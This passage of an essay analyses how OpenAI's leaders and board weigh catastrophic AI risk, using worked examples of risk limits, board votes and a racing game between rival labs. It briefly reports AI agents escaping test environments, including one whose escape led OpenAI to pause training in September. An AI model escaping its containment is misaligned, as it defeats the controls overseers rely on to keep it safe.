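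Altman and Brockman could have given a risk estimate by writing that they see, say, a 10% chance of people permanently losing control if OpenAI continues with its present safeguards. They could have given a risk limit by writing that OpenAI will stop if it comes to think that chance is above 2%. They would also have to say whether the limit covers one model or the whole programme, and whether it still applies if a rival would go ahead anyway. The last condition matters because the sentence compares losing control with a world that never gets superintelligence, and one company can't bring about that world by stopping.

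Altman came closer to naming a limit in October, on a Politico podcast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, quotes him saying that people should "accept bounded risks", meaning risks they understand, in exchange for the benefits and for liberty. He would not give up those benefits or that liberty for a world without major hacks or scams. But he said people should not accept "the really catastrophic risk". This limit is based on the kind of harm and doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe must be before people should refuse the risk.

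### Why a company has no single estimate

Even if Altman published his own figures, they would not be OpenAI's. A company's decision combines the views of many people, who differ in what they believe and what they want.

OpenAI's staff have disagreed publicly for years. In 2024, two of them, including the safety researcher Jan Leike, left after complaining that safety was taking a back seat. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints a joint reply in which the two said they believed in both "delivering on the tremendous upside" and working to reduce serious risks. They again weighed benefits against risks without giving numbers. A few weeks later, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI, as Burga (2024) reports in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding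 Dangers from the Public*.

Resignations can also change the average risk estimate inside a company without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 employees put the risk at 50% and the other 80 put it at 5%. The average is 14%. If the 20 leave, it falls to 5%, and the company looks more confident. Umoh describes the employees' choice as "exit" or "voice", terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who choose voice, staying to push for change, may be just as frightened as those who leave, but think they can do more good from inside.

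Investors' interests differ too. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *'Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen'*, and OpenAI's models run on Nvidia's chips. Like a builder's choice of shares over cash, the investment shows that Nvidia expects good returns if people survive, but it reveals very little about whether Nvidia expects them to survive.

The board has another purpose to consider, which is set out in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the articles as saying that the company exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not for "the private gain of any person". It also quotes Brockman as saying that the true mission is for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it. A director who took this purpose literally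 would leave OpenAI's profits out of V, while most investors would put them first. The director and an investor could agree that the risk was 10% and still set different limits on the risk they would accept.

A vote doesn't turn these views into one estimate. Here is an imaginary board of five:

| Director | Risk estimate | Risk limit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | build |
| B | 10% | 12% | build |
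| C | 20% | 25% | build |
| D | 40% | 10% | stop |
| E | 60% | 5% | stop |

The board votes three to two to build, although its average risk estimate is about 26% and its average limit is about 11%. A single person with those views would have stopped, as would one with the median estimate of 20% and the median limit of 10%. One person's decision to build shows that their estimate is below their limit, but a company's decision doesn't show this about its average board member. An outsider who doesn't know how each director voted can't infer it about any particular director either.

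Outside pressure also makes it harder to infer a company's view of the risk from its conduct. EconoTimes reported in November that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted a court to make OpenAI prevent its AI agents from escaping test environments, after at least 80 incidents. A company that slows down under such pressure may be worried about the court, the technology or both.

### Why not slow down alone?

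In *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, an interview Fortune published on 15 September 2026, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He said the company should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend.

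This rule for deciding when to stop uses the word "credible" where a risk limit would give a number. One executive might find a case credible if it left a 5% chance of disaster, while another might insist on 0.1%. They could agree on how dangerous a model was and still disagree about whether to train it.

Critics think that if Altman is so worried about speed, he could slow down. On 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced its own delay, Altman called for limits. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared the news to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and added, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

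OpenAI says companies need shared standards so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. Whether that is a good solution depends on what a company wants. Suppose two rival companies can each race or slow down. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 18% if only one does and 5% if neither does. The leader of one company values success at 1.2 if the companies tie, 1.3 if their own company wins and 1 if the rival wins. The table gives this leader's expected utility.

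| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's company races | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Leader's company slows down | 0.82 | 1.14 |

This leader will race if the rival races and slow down if the rival does, so they would keep to shared standards once they had good reason to trust the rival. But if winning is worth 1.5 to them, the top right figure rises to 1.23, and they will race whatever the rival does. Such a leader might still ask for shared standards, because they would prefer both companies slowing down to both racing, but they would break the agreement unless somebody enforced it.

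OpenAI's proposal would suit only the first kind of leader. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Faisal adds that it never mentions governments, although Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards between countries. Even agreeing on the rules looks difficult. The Information reports in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expects OpenAI to find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to accept one.

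OpenAI has slowed down alone for short periods. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported in August that OpenAI was slowing development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed environment. The November statement says this came at "a real competitive cost".

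The September pause partly answers the critics, but it also weakens OpenAI's argument, because a company that can pause alone once can presumably do so again. If safety alone set the pace, as Altman said it must, a competitive disadvantage would not be a reason to keep going. He could reply that OpenAI will stop alone when it can't make a safety case, and needs rivals to join in only for extra caution that he would like but doesn't consider essential. That position is consistent, but whether OpenAI stops would then depend on how strong a safety case has to be.

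On the day of the Times interview, Altman and Brockman appeared at the newspaper's DealBook Summit, where someone asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes his answer: "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He called racing "in the fog of war" a bad thing and asked for more caution.

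That uncertainty affects q. Suppose an executive thinks the risk is 20% if their company builds, and equally likely to be 10% or 50% if it stops, depending on how careful the rival is. Then q is the average, 30%, so the executive builds even without expecting any benefit. If the rival then opened its laboratories to inspection and proved to be careful, q would fall to 10% and the executive would stop, still believing that their own company's AI carried a 20% risk.
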